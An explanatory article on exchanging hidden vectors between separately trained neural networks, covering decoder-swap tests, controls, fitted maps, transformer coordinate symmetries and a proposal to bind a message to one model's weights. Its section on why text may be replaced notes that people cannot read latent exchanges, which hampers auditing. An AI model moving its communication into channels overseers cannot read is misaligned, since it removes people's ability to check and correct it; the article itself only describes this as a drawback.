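# Passing hidden representations between separately trained AI models, and binding a decoder to one model

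## What hidden representations are and what passing them between models involves

A hidden representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. One input often produces many vectors. Many researchers call them "latent representations". Ordinarily the vectors stay inside the model. A language model turns text into vectors and the vectors into more text, and only the text reaches a person or another model. But engineers can take the vectors out of one model and feed them into another, so that the two exchange internal states instead of words. This became practical for large language models around 2023 and 2024, when, as Liu notes in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), capable models with openly available weights became common. The obstacle is that a separately trained network usually cannot use the vectors the way the original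 network's later stages can, even if it has the same design and learned from the same data.

### A network that copies strings

In *Keys in the Weights*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network only to reproduce its input, a string of letters, digits and punctuation marks. The network's encoder turns the string into vectors of 256 numbers, one for each character and one each for a start marker and an end marker. The 14 characters of "secure message" therefore become 16 vectors, or 4,096 numbers. The decoder receives these vectors but not the string. It scores each of the 86 symbols in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. It then repeats this step, also taking its output so far as input, until it produces the end marker.

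The encoder and decoder each have four layers, which are stages of calculation that each pass their result to the next. What a layer calculates depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over eight passes through 6,000 practice strings, to give the correct next character a higher probability. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this process, most importantly the starting weights and usually also the order of the training data. A model instance is one set of trained weights, and the same architecture and training recipe can produce a different instance for each seed.

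Training doesn't reward any particular use of the 256 positions in a vector. If someone shuffled the positions in every vector the encoder produces and rearranged the decoder's weights to match, the network would copy strings exactly as before, but the numbers in each vector would be in different places. The encoder's code only has to work with the decoder trained alongside it, so each training run produces its own code.

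Self-decoding means reading a representation with the decoder trained alongside its encoder, and cross-decoding means reading it with another instance's decoder. Cross-decoding is zero-shot if nobody has fitted or trained anything for that pair of models beforehand. Its accuracy should be compared with chance, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 1/86, or about 1.16%, for 86 equally likely symbols. In Okatan and colleagues' experiment, self-decoding got 98.8% of characters right, and zero-shot cross-decoding between instances trained with two different seeds got about 1% right.

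### The parts of a transformer

The copying network is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the standard account of a transformer's parts, four of which matter for passing representations between models.

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (single characters in the copying network). It looks up each token in a table to get its token embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, and adds a signal for the token's position. Each layer then adds an update based on the context to the vector at each position, so a vector that began as "it" can end up containing information about the chicken or the road that "it" refers to. The vector as it leaves a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Its length is the same throughout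 the model, at 512 numbers in the original transformer and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta with 126 layers.

Attention is the operation that moves information from one token position to another. For every token, each attention unit computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token before it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing, then scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model, a token's keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store, the key-value cache, holds an entry for each token at each layer.

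After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Most language models have no separate encoder. For them, the encoder is everything below the point where someone extracts a vector, and the decoder is everything above the point where they insert it.

### What one model can send another

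The output of a finished encoder, as in the copying network, is the simplest thing to send, because the architecture is already divided at that point. With a language model, one can instead send hidden states from the last layer or a middle one. For example, in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect the last-layer state for every token of a plan that one model has written, pass the states through a small trained converter, and insert them into the second model's input where token embeddings would normally go.

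A key-value cache carries more and can replace text altogether. *Agent Primitives* (2026) points out that once a transformer has stored the keys and values for a text, its further output depends on them and no longer on the words. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can therefore continue as though it had processed the text itself, provided that both models use the same weights and encode positions in the same way. The cache is also the largest option. For a 1,000-token text and a model with 32 layers and states of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the last-layer states take up about 8 megabytes. The full cache takes up over 500 megabytes if keys and values are as wide as the state, although many models use narrower ones.

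All of these are by-products of ordinary computation. Researchers can also train models to produce vectors that serve only as messages. This idea is older than large language models, and Liu traces it to work from 2016 on teams of agents that learned by trial and error. In a current example, Marincat's *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) connects four copies of a small language model in a relay. Each copy passes the next only a packet of two vectors, each with 896 numbers. Learned messages can be short because training can compress what the receiver needs into a few vectors, but they have meaning only because the sender and receiver were trained together.

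### Why leave text behind

Any two language models can communicate in text, whoever made them, and people can check the messages. The objections to text are that it is slow and loses detail. The sender generates a message one token at a time, running all its layers for each, and the receiver then has to process the same tokens from the beginning. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report in *Latent Cache Flow* that a converted cache message between models with different contexts was 8.5 times faster than a text message. Du and colleagues compressed messages to as few as eight vectors and cut communication time by a factor of up to 24.

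Such gains depend on circumstances. Liu gives a break-even condition, in which S is the size of the message and B the bandwidth of the connection:

time saved > set-up time + S/B + time to convert the message + time to insert it

At one gigabit per second, the 8 megabytes of hidden states in the example above take less than a tenth of a second to send, and the 500-megabyte cache takes more than four seconds. On a single machine, the transfer may take almost no time. If the message is short and the network is slow, writing it out as text can be quicker.

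The argument that hidden states carry more detail than text rests on what is lost when a model selects a token. Just before the selection, the hidden state determines a probability for every possible next token, so it reflects the alternatives and how close they came. Afterwards, only the chosen token remains. A choice among the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1's vocabulary conveys at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each occupies 131,072 bits, though papers in this field often quote a more cautious 40,000. Du and colleagues add that much of a written message keeps the language coherent but tells the receiver little. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) makes the milder and better supported claim that text may omit useful details.

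Comparing bits overstates the advantage of vectors, because a written message can have hundreds of tokens and a vector's storage size is only an upper limit on the information it conveys. A hidden state also contains only what the sender's weights computed from the sender's input. If a receiver with identical weights gets that whole input as text, it can recompute the state, so sending the vector saves time but adds no information. Sending the vector can preserve more detail only when the sender would otherwise summarize something the receiver has not seen. Even then, a channel's greater capacity does not establish that the receiver uses what comes through it, as Zhang and Emu (2026) caution in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. People also cannot read the exchange, which is a serious drawback wherever somebody has to audit it.

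### How closely two models are related

Whether a receiver can use another model's vector depends heavily on how the two models were made. The cases in the research fall into six degrees of relatedness, from closest to most distant.

| Relation | What the models share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every weight, bit for bit | Nothing |
| Same seed and recipe | Starting weights, data, data order, settings | Rounding, if hardware or software differs |
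| Same starting weights, different data order | Starting weights, data, settings | The order of the training examples |
| Fine-tuned relatives | A trained base model | The further training each received |
| Same recipe, another seed | Architecture, data, settings | Starting weights and usually data order |
| Different architecture | At most the data and the task | Number and size of layers, often the tokens, all weights |

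An exact copy of a model can use the original's vectors without conversion because it performs the same calculation. Retraining with the same seed often doesn't produce an exact copy, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics processor may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the terms in sequence. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the account of a training run designed for outside auditing, therefore distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from bitwise reproducibility (the same result on different hardware). According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform but generally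 don't guarantee the same result across processor types or software versions.

Tiny discrepancies can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights led to vastly different final models. Okatan and colleagues, however, retrained their copying network with the same seed and got a bit-for-bit match, and the retrained network's decoder worked perfectly well on the original's vectors. They limit this finding to their own hardware and software, so it is safer to compare the weights of two models trained from the same seed before assuming they are copies.

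Models that start from the same weights but see their training data in a different order may or may not remain compatible. Marincat trained six relays and inserted packets from each into every other, testing 30 directions in all. The relays had to apply a chain of operations to one of 17 values, and the packets carried the intermediate result. One pair of relays with the same starting weights exchanged packets without error in both directions. In a second such pair, accuracy fell to 87.5% in the worst test condition one way and to 75% the other way. The remaining 26 directions joined relays with different starting weights, and all failed. On the values set aside for testing, unconverted packets led to the right answer 4% of the time, against a chance level of 6%. The two pairs show that shared starting weights can be enough for compatibility, but they are too few to show how often.

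Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a new task or subject. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small addition, so two descendants of one base model can remain very similar. Liu describes the hidden states of such models as close but not identical, and some systems add a trained converter between them. This similarity does not extend to parts that each descendant learned from scratch. All six of Marincat's relays contained the same frozen language model. Only the trained additions, including the parts that write and read packets, started from different weights, and that was enough to make the packets unintelligible.

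*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run at a given size used a different seed, which changed the starting weights and the composition of the data batches. Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate classifiers trained on each model's hidden states recovered similar amounts of grammatical and semantic information from all seeds. This fits well with the failure of cross-decoding in the copying network, because two models can hold the same information in forms that a decoder made for one cannot use in the other.

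Passing hidden representations between models with different architectures may be impossible without converting them first. A receiving model that takes vectors of 5,120 numbers cannot accept one of 4,096, and the two models may split the same sentence into different tokens.

The order of the six relations is a rough expectation. Long fine-tuning could move a model further from its base than changing the data order moves a small network. The kind of message also matters, as the packets show.

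### Two opposite aims

Most people who work on these channels want a message that many models can read. They look for training methods that make representations compatible, or for an adapter, a fitted map that converts one model's vectors into a form another model can use. Okatan and colleagues instead treat the failure of cross-decoding as useful. They propose that a representation only one model instance can decode might control access to a message, with that instance's weights serving as the key.

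Every test in the following sections serves one or both of these aims. A cross-decoding score at chance level is a failure for an engineer connecting two models, but encouraging for one who wants to exclude outsiders. The two aims also need different amounts of evidence. A single adapter that works on new messages is enough to show that one model can read another's messages. Showing that only one model can read a message takes more evidence, because the claim has to hold against every adapter an outsider could build.

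## Testing whether one model can read another's representation

The simplest test of whether model B can read model A's representations is to swap the decoders and look at the output. It has five steps.

1. Choose inputs that neither model saw in training, and use the same ones for every pair of models.
2. Run A's encoder on each input and save the vectors, together with anything else the decoder needs, such as the mask that marks unused positions in a batch.
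3. Decode the saved vectors with A's own decoder (self-decoding).
4. Decode the same saved vectors with B's decoder (cross-decoding), choosing output symbols by the same rule.
5. Exchange the roles of A and B, because one direction can work better than the other.

Since the vectors stay fixed, any difference in score between steps 3 and 4 comes from the decoder. But a difference between the two models' codes is only one of several possible causes of a low score in step 4, and a high score can also be misleading.

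### The controls

Self-decoding shows that A's vectors contain the input in a recoverable form. B's decoder needs the same check on B's own vectors, because a badly trained decoder would fail on vectors from any model.

To check the transfer software, the tester loads A's weights into a second model and sends A's vectors to this copy by the same route they take to B. The copy should get the same score as A. If it does worse, the fault lies in the transfer. For example, the program may have lost the mask or put the vectors in the wrong order. Without this control, such a fault would look like incompatibility between A and B.

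A same-seed retraining shows whether somebody who knows the recipe and the seed can rebuild a working decoder. The result means little until the tester has compared the retrained model's weights with A's. If they match bit for bit, the retrained model is another exact copy. If they differ, the swap measures how much difference a decoder tolerates. Even two runs on one machine can differ. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, describes an optional feature that times several algorithms and picks the fastest, which can vary between runs.

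If some symbols are more common than others, the fair chance level is the score of the best guess that ignores the message. This can be much higher than the score from picking symbols uniformly at random. For example, a decoder that produced only spaces would get more than a tenth of the characters in ordinary English right.

In the last control, B receives the vectors for a different input, and the tester scores B's output against the original input. This shows whether B can do well without using the content of the message. Zhang and Emu found that this was partly true when they passed internal states between language models solving competition mathematics problems. With the smaller of their two models, messages about the right problem raised accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no message, and messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points. More than half of the gain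 therefore did not depend on information about the problem, although these figures are rough because the test used only 60 problems. Zhang and Emu also check the replacement procedure by putting the correct message back in place of the mismatched one, which must make the difference disappear completely.

### The copying network

Okatan and colleagues applied all of these controls except the mismatch to their string-copying network. They trained three models that differed only in their random seed. The strings contained 8 to 30 randomly chosen characters, so a decoder could not fill in a character from its neighbors, as it often could in English text. Every pair of models received the same 768 test strings.

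They scored the output in three ways. Exact match is the share of strings without errors. Token accuracy is the share of characters that are correct and in the right place. Edit similarity is based on the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the original string, rescaled so that 100% means the two are identical.

| Encoder | Decoder | Exact match | Token accuracy | Edit similarity |
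|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Model 1 | 91.80% | 98.82% | 99.39% |
| Model 1 | Exact copy of model 1 | 91.80% | 98.82% | 99.39% |
| Model 1 | Same-seed retraining | 91.80% | 98.82% | 99.39% |
| Model 1 | Model 2 | 0% | 1.03% | 4.18% |
| Model 1 | Model 3 | 0% | 0.98% | 3.41% |
| Model 2 | Model 2 | 88.54% | 98.49% | 99.30% |
| Model 3 | Model 3 | 86.46% | 97.88% | 98.94% |

All three models copied well, and the exact copy matched model 1's scores, so neither poor training nor a fault in the swapping code explains the collapse. None of the 768 strings matched exactly, so the true exact-match rate is very probably below 0.4%. Token accuracy is at chance. It is slightly below 1.16%, as expected when missing and surplus characters count as errors. The edit similarities of about 4% probably don't indicate partial success either. Okatan and colleagues give no chance level for this measure,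 but two unrelated strings usually score a little above zero because insertions and deletions can line up a few matching characters.

The missing mismatch control matters little here, because a decoder that ignored the message could not have scored well. Two random strings agree at about one position in 83 (three of the 86 symbols are special markers).

The abstract of *Keys in the Weights* reports that self-decoding produced over 91% exact matches and got over 98% of tokens right. Only the best of the three models reached 91%, and model 3 fell just short of 98% on tokens. A university presentation by Okatan gives the full range of exact-match rates, 86% to 92%. The main finding still holds, because the gap between self-decoding and cross-decoding is very large for all of these values. Okatan and colleagues write that no cross-decoded pair produced an exact match, but they print scores only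 for the two pairs in which model 1 is the sender.

The same-seed retraining produced a second exact copy of model 1. Okatan and colleagues measured a distance of zero between its weights and model 1's, compared with about 325 between models with different seeds. They say the retraining ran on a different device, but the two devices were probably of the same kind, because a bit-for-bit match between a graphics processor and an ordinary processor would be surprising.

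As a result, every decoder either had exactly the sender's weights or came from an entirely different starting point. Okatan and colleagues conclude that decoding succeeds only when the weights are identical, but their data cannot show this, because they did not test a decoder whose weights differed slightly from the sender's.

To express the gap as one number, they define the binding advantage:

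binding advantage = self-decoding accuracy − cross-decoding accuracy

Both terms of the binding advantage are token accuracies. Okatan and colleagues round them to 98% and 1%, which gives an advantage of about 97 percentage points. The unrounded figures for model 1 as sender give nearly 98. The measure is convenient within one experiment, but it should not be compared across tasks, because it cannot normally exceed self-decoding accuracy minus the chance level. For a message with two equally likely answers, that limit is about 50 points, however incompatible the models are. The measure also covers only zero-shot decoding, so an adapter could remove the whole gap even when the advantage is 97 points. Okatan and colleagues propose using the effect for access control and discuss this risk, but they report no test of an adapter.

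### Packets that carry one number

The relays in Marincat's *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) provide a test with fitted maps, using models more closely related than two seeds of the copying network. Each relay consists of four copies of the same language model, called cells, which also share their trained additions. The first cell reads a starting value from 0 to 16. Each later cell either applies an operation, such as multiplying by 3 and adding 6, or passes the value on. Numbers wrap around at 17, so 18 becomes 1. A cell can read only its own part of the problem and the packet from the cell before it, so the packet has to carry the running value.

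Packets need their own version of the self-decoding check before anyone moves them between models. Marincat inserted a packet from one problem into another with the same running value, within the same relay. In six relays, the answer stayed correct in 94% to 100% of cases. Deleting the packets or replacing them with noise reduced accuracy to 11% or less.

A relay can fail this check and still perform its task well. Another relay, in which every cell could read the whole problem, solved 84% of the three-step problems and needed its packets to do so. But when Marincat moved those packets to other problems with the same running value, the answer was right only 12% to 25% of the time. The packets depended on the problem they came from, so if they had failed in a second model, nobody could have told whether the two models' codes differed or the packets were useless outside their original context.

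In a follow-up study, Marincat then transplanted packets between the six relays that passed, in all 30 donor-recipient pairings. Each transplant replaces a packet in the recipient relay with one from the donor, and the rest of the recipient then has to produce the answer that the donor's value implies. The study also covers whether an inherited interface helps a relay learn a new task.

Marincat tried each transplant first with the raw packet and then with three kinds of fitted map:

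- an orthogonal map, which can only rotate or reflect the vectors, fitted by Procrustes alignment (a closed-form method that finds the orthogonal map best matching one set of points to another);
- an affine linear map, which can also stretch, skew and shift them;
- a small neural network with 64 hidden units.

Marincat guards carefully against maps that merely memorize. Of the 17 values, Marincat used nine to fit the maps and kept eight for testing. The test packets also came from different problems with different wording. Marincat fitted the main maps on only two of the relay's four packet positions, leaving the other two for testing. Before computing any score, Marincat set the rule that a pair had to reach 90% in every test condition to pass. As a mismatch control, Marincat inserted packets under the wrong value's label, which was expected to make correct answers disappear.

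All six relays scored 100% with their own packets. One pair with shared starting weights exchanged raw packets without error, and its mismatch control gave 0%. This pair is the intermediate case that the copying network lacks, and it shows that a decoder does not always need exactly the sender's weights. The second pair with shared starting weights was only partly compatible and missed the pass mark in both directions.

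The 26 directions between relays with different starting weights failed with every fitted map too. Marincat reports these scores:

| Map applied to the packet | Eight new values: mean (range) | Nine fitted values at new positions: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 4.1% (0–25.0%) | – |
| Orthogonal | 35.6% (2.5–70.0%) | 99.8% (88.9–100%) |
| Affine linear | 19.9% (0–42.5%) | – |
| Small neural network | 10.3% (0–32.5%) | – |

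Chance is 5.9%. Fitting a separate map for each packet position did not make any failed pair work. The 26 directions amount to fewer than 26 independent observations, because they all come from the same six relays, and only two starting points appear with more than one data order.

### What a map fitted on nine values can show

The failure of the fitted maps is much weaker evidence than the failure of the raw packets, because the nine values determine only a small part of a map. Each of a packet's two vectors has 896 numbers, but nine points differ from their average along at most eight directions. Even if one map serves both vectors, the nine values fix its behavior along at most 16 of the 896 directions. An orthogonal map in 896 dimensions has 896 × 895 / 2, or about 401,000, independent angles, and matching 16 directions determines only about 14,000 of them. Packets that carry the same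 value also vary a little, which adds some constraints, but these may not involve the directions that distinguish the eight missing values.

Even if a perfect orthogonal map between two relays exists, Procrustes alignment on nine values could miss it, because a vast number of other orthogonal maps fit those nine equally well but send the other eight values to different places. The scores in the table fit this explanation. The orthogonal map carried the nine fitted values to new packet positions almost perfectly. On the new values it averaged six times the chance level, so what it had learned was partly relevant to them. The two more flexible maps did worse on the new values, as expected when a method has too many adjustable parameters for its data.

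Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, show how strongly the number of examples can affect such a test. They trained a network on recordings of human movement in two data formats, with a separate input stage for each format and shared layers in between. Each clip's representation had 128 numbers. They then fitted an orthogonal map from one format's representations to the other's and used it to search for each clip's counterpart among 4,384 candidates. With 16 paired clips for fitting, the map found 10% to 16% of the counterparts. With 64 pairs it found 62% to 66%, and with all 20,942 pairs 79% to 83%. The models were the same throughout. A good map existed all along, and 16 pairs were too few to find it. (The clips came from a network with shared layers and the task was retrieval, so the number of pairs that sufficed there does not carry over to Marincat's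 relays.)

Fitting the maps on all 17 values would not have solved Marincat's problem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can usually send 17 points anywhere, so success would have shown little more than that the map had memorized the pairs. Holding back some values was right, but the messages have too few distinct contents for either success or failure to be decisive. A better test would use messages with thousands of possible contents, such as the copying network's strings, and keep many of them for testing.

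The audit is evidence against the simple possibility that all six relays arranged the 17 values in the same compact pattern, such as the same order around a circle. If they had, nine values would have been enough to fix the rotation from one relay to another, and that rotation would also have matched the other eight. That did not happen for any pair with different starting weights. Marincat similarly concludes that the tested maps failed, but that this does not prove that alignment is impossible or that the codes are private ciphers.

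### How to read the results

Scores between chance and self-decoding are the hardest to interpret. They can mean that the two codes overlap, as Brito and colleagues found after training their network to give 64 paired clips similar representations in both formats. When they decoded one format's vectors with the other format's decoder, the average error in joint position was 74 to 80 millimeters, compared with about 44 for self-decoding. The decoder recovered much of the message, but less accurately.

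An intermediate score can also come from a weak receiver. In an additional case study, Marincat exchanged packets between two relays with the same starting weights. One had learned with each cell restricted to its own part of the problem, while the other's cells could read everything. At the last handover between cells, the restricted relay gave the answer implied by the unrestricted relay's packets 65% of the time, and the unrestricted relay gave the answer implied by the restricted relay's packets 27.5% of the time. This gap comes mostly from how well each relay reads packets from another problem, whichever relay sent them, rather than from a difference between their codes. When given its own packets from other problems, the restricted relay followed them 100% of the time and the unrestricted relay 42.5%. Dividing each cross-model score by the recipient's score on its own packets gives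 0.65 in both directions.

A test that uses a fitted map also needs a control with untrained encoders. Brito and colleagues fitted maps to the output of encoders with random weights. With a flexible method and all 20,942 pairs, they matched 74% of the clips, compared with 96% for trained encoders. With 256 pairs, they matched 7% for untrained encoders and 67% for trained ones. So when a flexible map fitted on a very large number of examples works, it shows that the message is readable, but not that the two models have learned similar representations.

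| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Self-decoding is poor in either model | The swap cannot separate incompatible codes from a weak encoder or decoder |
| An exact copy scores lower than self-decoding | The software that moves the vectors has a fault |
| A same-seed retraining scores lower than self-decoding | Its weights differ from the original's, by enough to matter to the decoder |
| Cross-decoding is at chance and the other controls are sound | The receiver cannot read the sender zero-shot, though an adapter may still work |
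| Cross-decoding is between chance and self-decoding | The codes overlap, or the receiver is weak; its score on its own messages helps to tell which |
| Matched and mismatched messages score equally well | The receiver gets its answers without using the content of the message |
| Cross-decoding equals self-decoding and mismatched messages score at chance | The receiver can read this kind of message zero-shot |
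| A fitted map works only on the messages used to fit it | The examples may be too few or too alike, so a usable map may still exist |
| A fitted map works on new messages | The receiver can read the sender through an adapter, however low the zero-shot score |

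## Finding out why decoding fails

When two well-trained models cannot decode each other's hidden representations, as in the copying network, the usual cause is that they encode the same information in different coordinates. Shuffled positions are the simplest such difference, and the same reasoning applies to many others.

Let E be an encoder and D the decoder trained with it, so that D(E(x)) is the model's output for an input x. Let Q be any invertible map, meaning any operation on vectors that a second operation, Q⁻¹, undoes exactly. Now build another model. Its encoder computes E(x) and then applies Q, and its decoder applies Q⁻¹ and then D. The output is

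D(Q⁻¹(Q(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

The two models give the same output for every input, so they have the same training loss. But if the first model's decoder receives the second model's vectors, it computes D(Q(E(x))) without undoing Q.

There are infinitely many choices of Q, and the seed determines which one a training run produces. Starting weights usually come from a random distribution that favors no direction. Plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, preserves this symmetry because rotating the starting point rotates the whole training path. Every rotated version of a trained model was therefore as likely an outcome as the model itself.

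### Four compass directions

Suppose two models each represent the compass directions as points in a plane, and each model's decoder picks the direction whose point in that model is closest to the vector it receives.

| Message | Model A's vector | Model B's vector | What B reads in A's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | West |
| East | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | North |
| South | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | East |
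| West | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | South |

B decodes all four messages incorrectly, even though the distances between directions are the same in both models (√2 between neighbors, 2 between opposites). B's layout is A's layout rotated a quarter turn clockwise, so converting each of A's vectors from (x, y) to (y, −x) makes B decode every message correctly.

Guessing would get one message in four right, so B's score of zero is worse than chance. This is specific to the example, where the rotation moves each point exactly onto another. In a 256-dimensional space, an arbitrary rotation moves most vectors to regions the decoder was not trained on, and its output is close to random.

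The distances also don't determine which turn is needed, because a square looks the same after any quarter turn. Finding the map normally takes paired examples, which are inputs with known vectors from both models.

### Which coordinate changes a transformer allows

The derivation assumed a decoder that can absorb any Q, but a real transformer contains fixed operations that not every Q can pass through. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) work out which transformations each part of a transformer allows.

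| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position separately | Any reordering; some common designs also allow rescaling |
| Attention units within a layer | Any reordering, because the model adds up their outputs |
| Queries and keys within one attention unit | Any invertible map on one, with a compensating map on the other |
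| The main vector stream, to which every layer adds its update | Rotations and reflections, under conditions that depend on normalization |

(Many current models mark positions by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the third row.)

These changes seem to account for much of the difference between real models. Theus and colleagues applied suitable changes to independently trained GPT-2 models and could then blend the models' weights with little or no increase in error.

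Rotating the main stream requires adjusting the whole model together. According to *ARO* (2026), every matrix that reads from the stream must be multiplied by the rotation on one side, and every matrix that writes to it by the matching rotation on the other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a language model with 200 million weights in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The model's error barely changed, and changing the training seed made a much larger difference. However, their model used a simplified normalization step, and the normalization in ordinary models limits which rotations can be used.

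Normalization keeps vectors at a manageable size. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but the gains are tied to individual coordinates, so they rule out most rotations. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries first. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place, a LayerNorm model allows any reordering of the coordinates and a flip of all signs at once, while an RMSNorm model allows any reordering and a separate sign flip for each coordinate. Coordinate 17 in one RMSNorm model can therefore match coordinate 203 in another with its sign flipped. Multiplying the gains into the neighboring weight matrices makes full rotations possible again.

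The signs matter in practice. Sweeney relabeled the coordinates of a Qwen2.5 model and moved a small trained addition for judging the sentiment of sentences into the relabeled copy. The addition's accuracy was 94.5% originally and 94.4% in the copy with the right order and signs. With the right order but no sign flips, it fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, further narrows the outcome of training. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first, so Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes how rotating a network's weights, training it and rotating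 back gives the same model under gradient descent but a different one under Adam.

Singh (2026) confirmed this in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, using pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention units. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from rounding, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. Adam makes some rotated solutions more likely than others, but reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect how Adam works, so the order and signs depend on the seed. For a stream of 4,096 coordinates, the signs alone allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ versions.

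Models from separate training runs rarely differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates. Sweeney searched for the best way to reorder Qwen2's coordinates and flip their signs to match those of Qwen2.5, the next generation of the same model family. On new text, the resulting mapping predicted Qwen2.5's values less accurately than their average would have. Across the pairs of models tested, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly kept its coordinates, which explains why they can often exchange vectors with little or no conversion.

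### Other causes and their signs

A different offset or scale is the easiest problem to detect. Suppose model A had added 5 to the first number of every compass vector. All four vectors would lie far to the right, and B would decode each of them as north. So if a receiver gives nearly the same output for every message, an offset is a likely cause. Comparing the two models' average vectors and typical vector lengths shows whether their offset or scale differs.

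Offsets of this kind probably arise even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random text to untrained transformers and found that the vectors for different inputs clustered around a common direction, which depended on the seed. With one seed, a model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for 10.2% of long inputs. With another seed, it favored a different token, even though the token embeddings were the same. Li and colleagues report that enough of this bias persists through training to identify a model's seed.

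Decoding can also fail because a few coordinates are very large. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the sender's large values fall in coordinates where the receiver's are normally small, they can outweigh the rest of the vector. This problem shows up as a handful of coordinates accounting for most of a vector's length. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer, after ruling out normalization and finding strong evidence against rounding. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation. It used a modified optimizer that keeps Adam's running statistics in rotated coordinates, and the extreme values almost disappeared.

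If the vector is taken from one layer and inserted at a different one, even an exact copy of the sender will fail to decode it there. When the two models have different architectures, there is no exact copy to test, and the only sign of a layer mismatch may be that decoding works better with another pair of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, and the best of 1,024 scores will look good partly by luck. Researchers should choose the pair on one set of inputs and report its score on another.

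If the two models tokenize differently, decoding fails on some texts and not others. For example, if one model splits "unreadable" into two tokens and the other into three, their vectors line up before that word but not after it. If the problem is a mismatch in position, the receiver can use a vector at its original position in the sequence but not further along. This mostly affects attention keys, because many models encode position in them.

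The last possibility is that the models have learned different things. Training a new decoder directly on the sender's vectors tests for this. If that decoder cannot recover the information, no adapter can. Another sign is that decoding works in one direction but not the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that one representation often predicts a second well while the second cannot reconstruct the first, because the second has lost information.

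### What remains after a rotation

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) looked for model-specific differences in five small networks that recognize handwritten digits and differ only in their seed. They trained the networks until the vectors for each digit nearly coincided and the averages for the ten digits were about equally far apart, a state called neural collapse. Networks in this state have almost the same geometry, so a rotation should convert well between them.

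For each of the 20 ordered pairs, Truong and Phan fitted an orthogonal map and used it to attach one network's final scoring step to the other network's vectors. On new images, the transplanted step reproduced the donor's scores with an error of 12% to 19%. Fitting the map on fresh sets of images hardly changed the error. The error also didn't come from directions that the examples left undetermined, which was the problem with Marincat's relays. In the networks they checked, the vectors varied along only 45 to 50 of their 512 directions, and randomizing the map in the other directions had no effect on the scores.

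They then tested whether the remaining differences identify the donor. For each pair, they averaged the ten scores over all images of each digit, which gives a table of 100 numbers, and matched it to tables made from other images. This identified the donor in all 20 cases. The probability of that by chance is 1 in 120, the lowest possible in a test with five networks. Using only the accuracy on each digit identified donors no better than guessing.

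The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Both tables in a comparison come from the same transplanted scoring step, so any consistent quirk is enough for a match, including an imperfection in the fitted map. Before Truong and Phan subtracted what all donors shared, the tables were nearly identical. An orthogonal map also cannot remove every difference in coordinates. The neurons in these networks pass positive values through unchanged, so doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights applied to it leaves the result the same. Some of the 12% to 19% may come from such rescaling, which a general linear map could undo. Truong and Phan claim only that the signal is detectable, and they did not test whether it affects a receiver. An error of this size in the scores need not change which digit scores highest.

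### What similarity scores measure

Researchers often compare two models with a similarity score instead of by decoding. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) distinguishes many such scores by the mappings they permit. Three of these scores appear throughout this literature.

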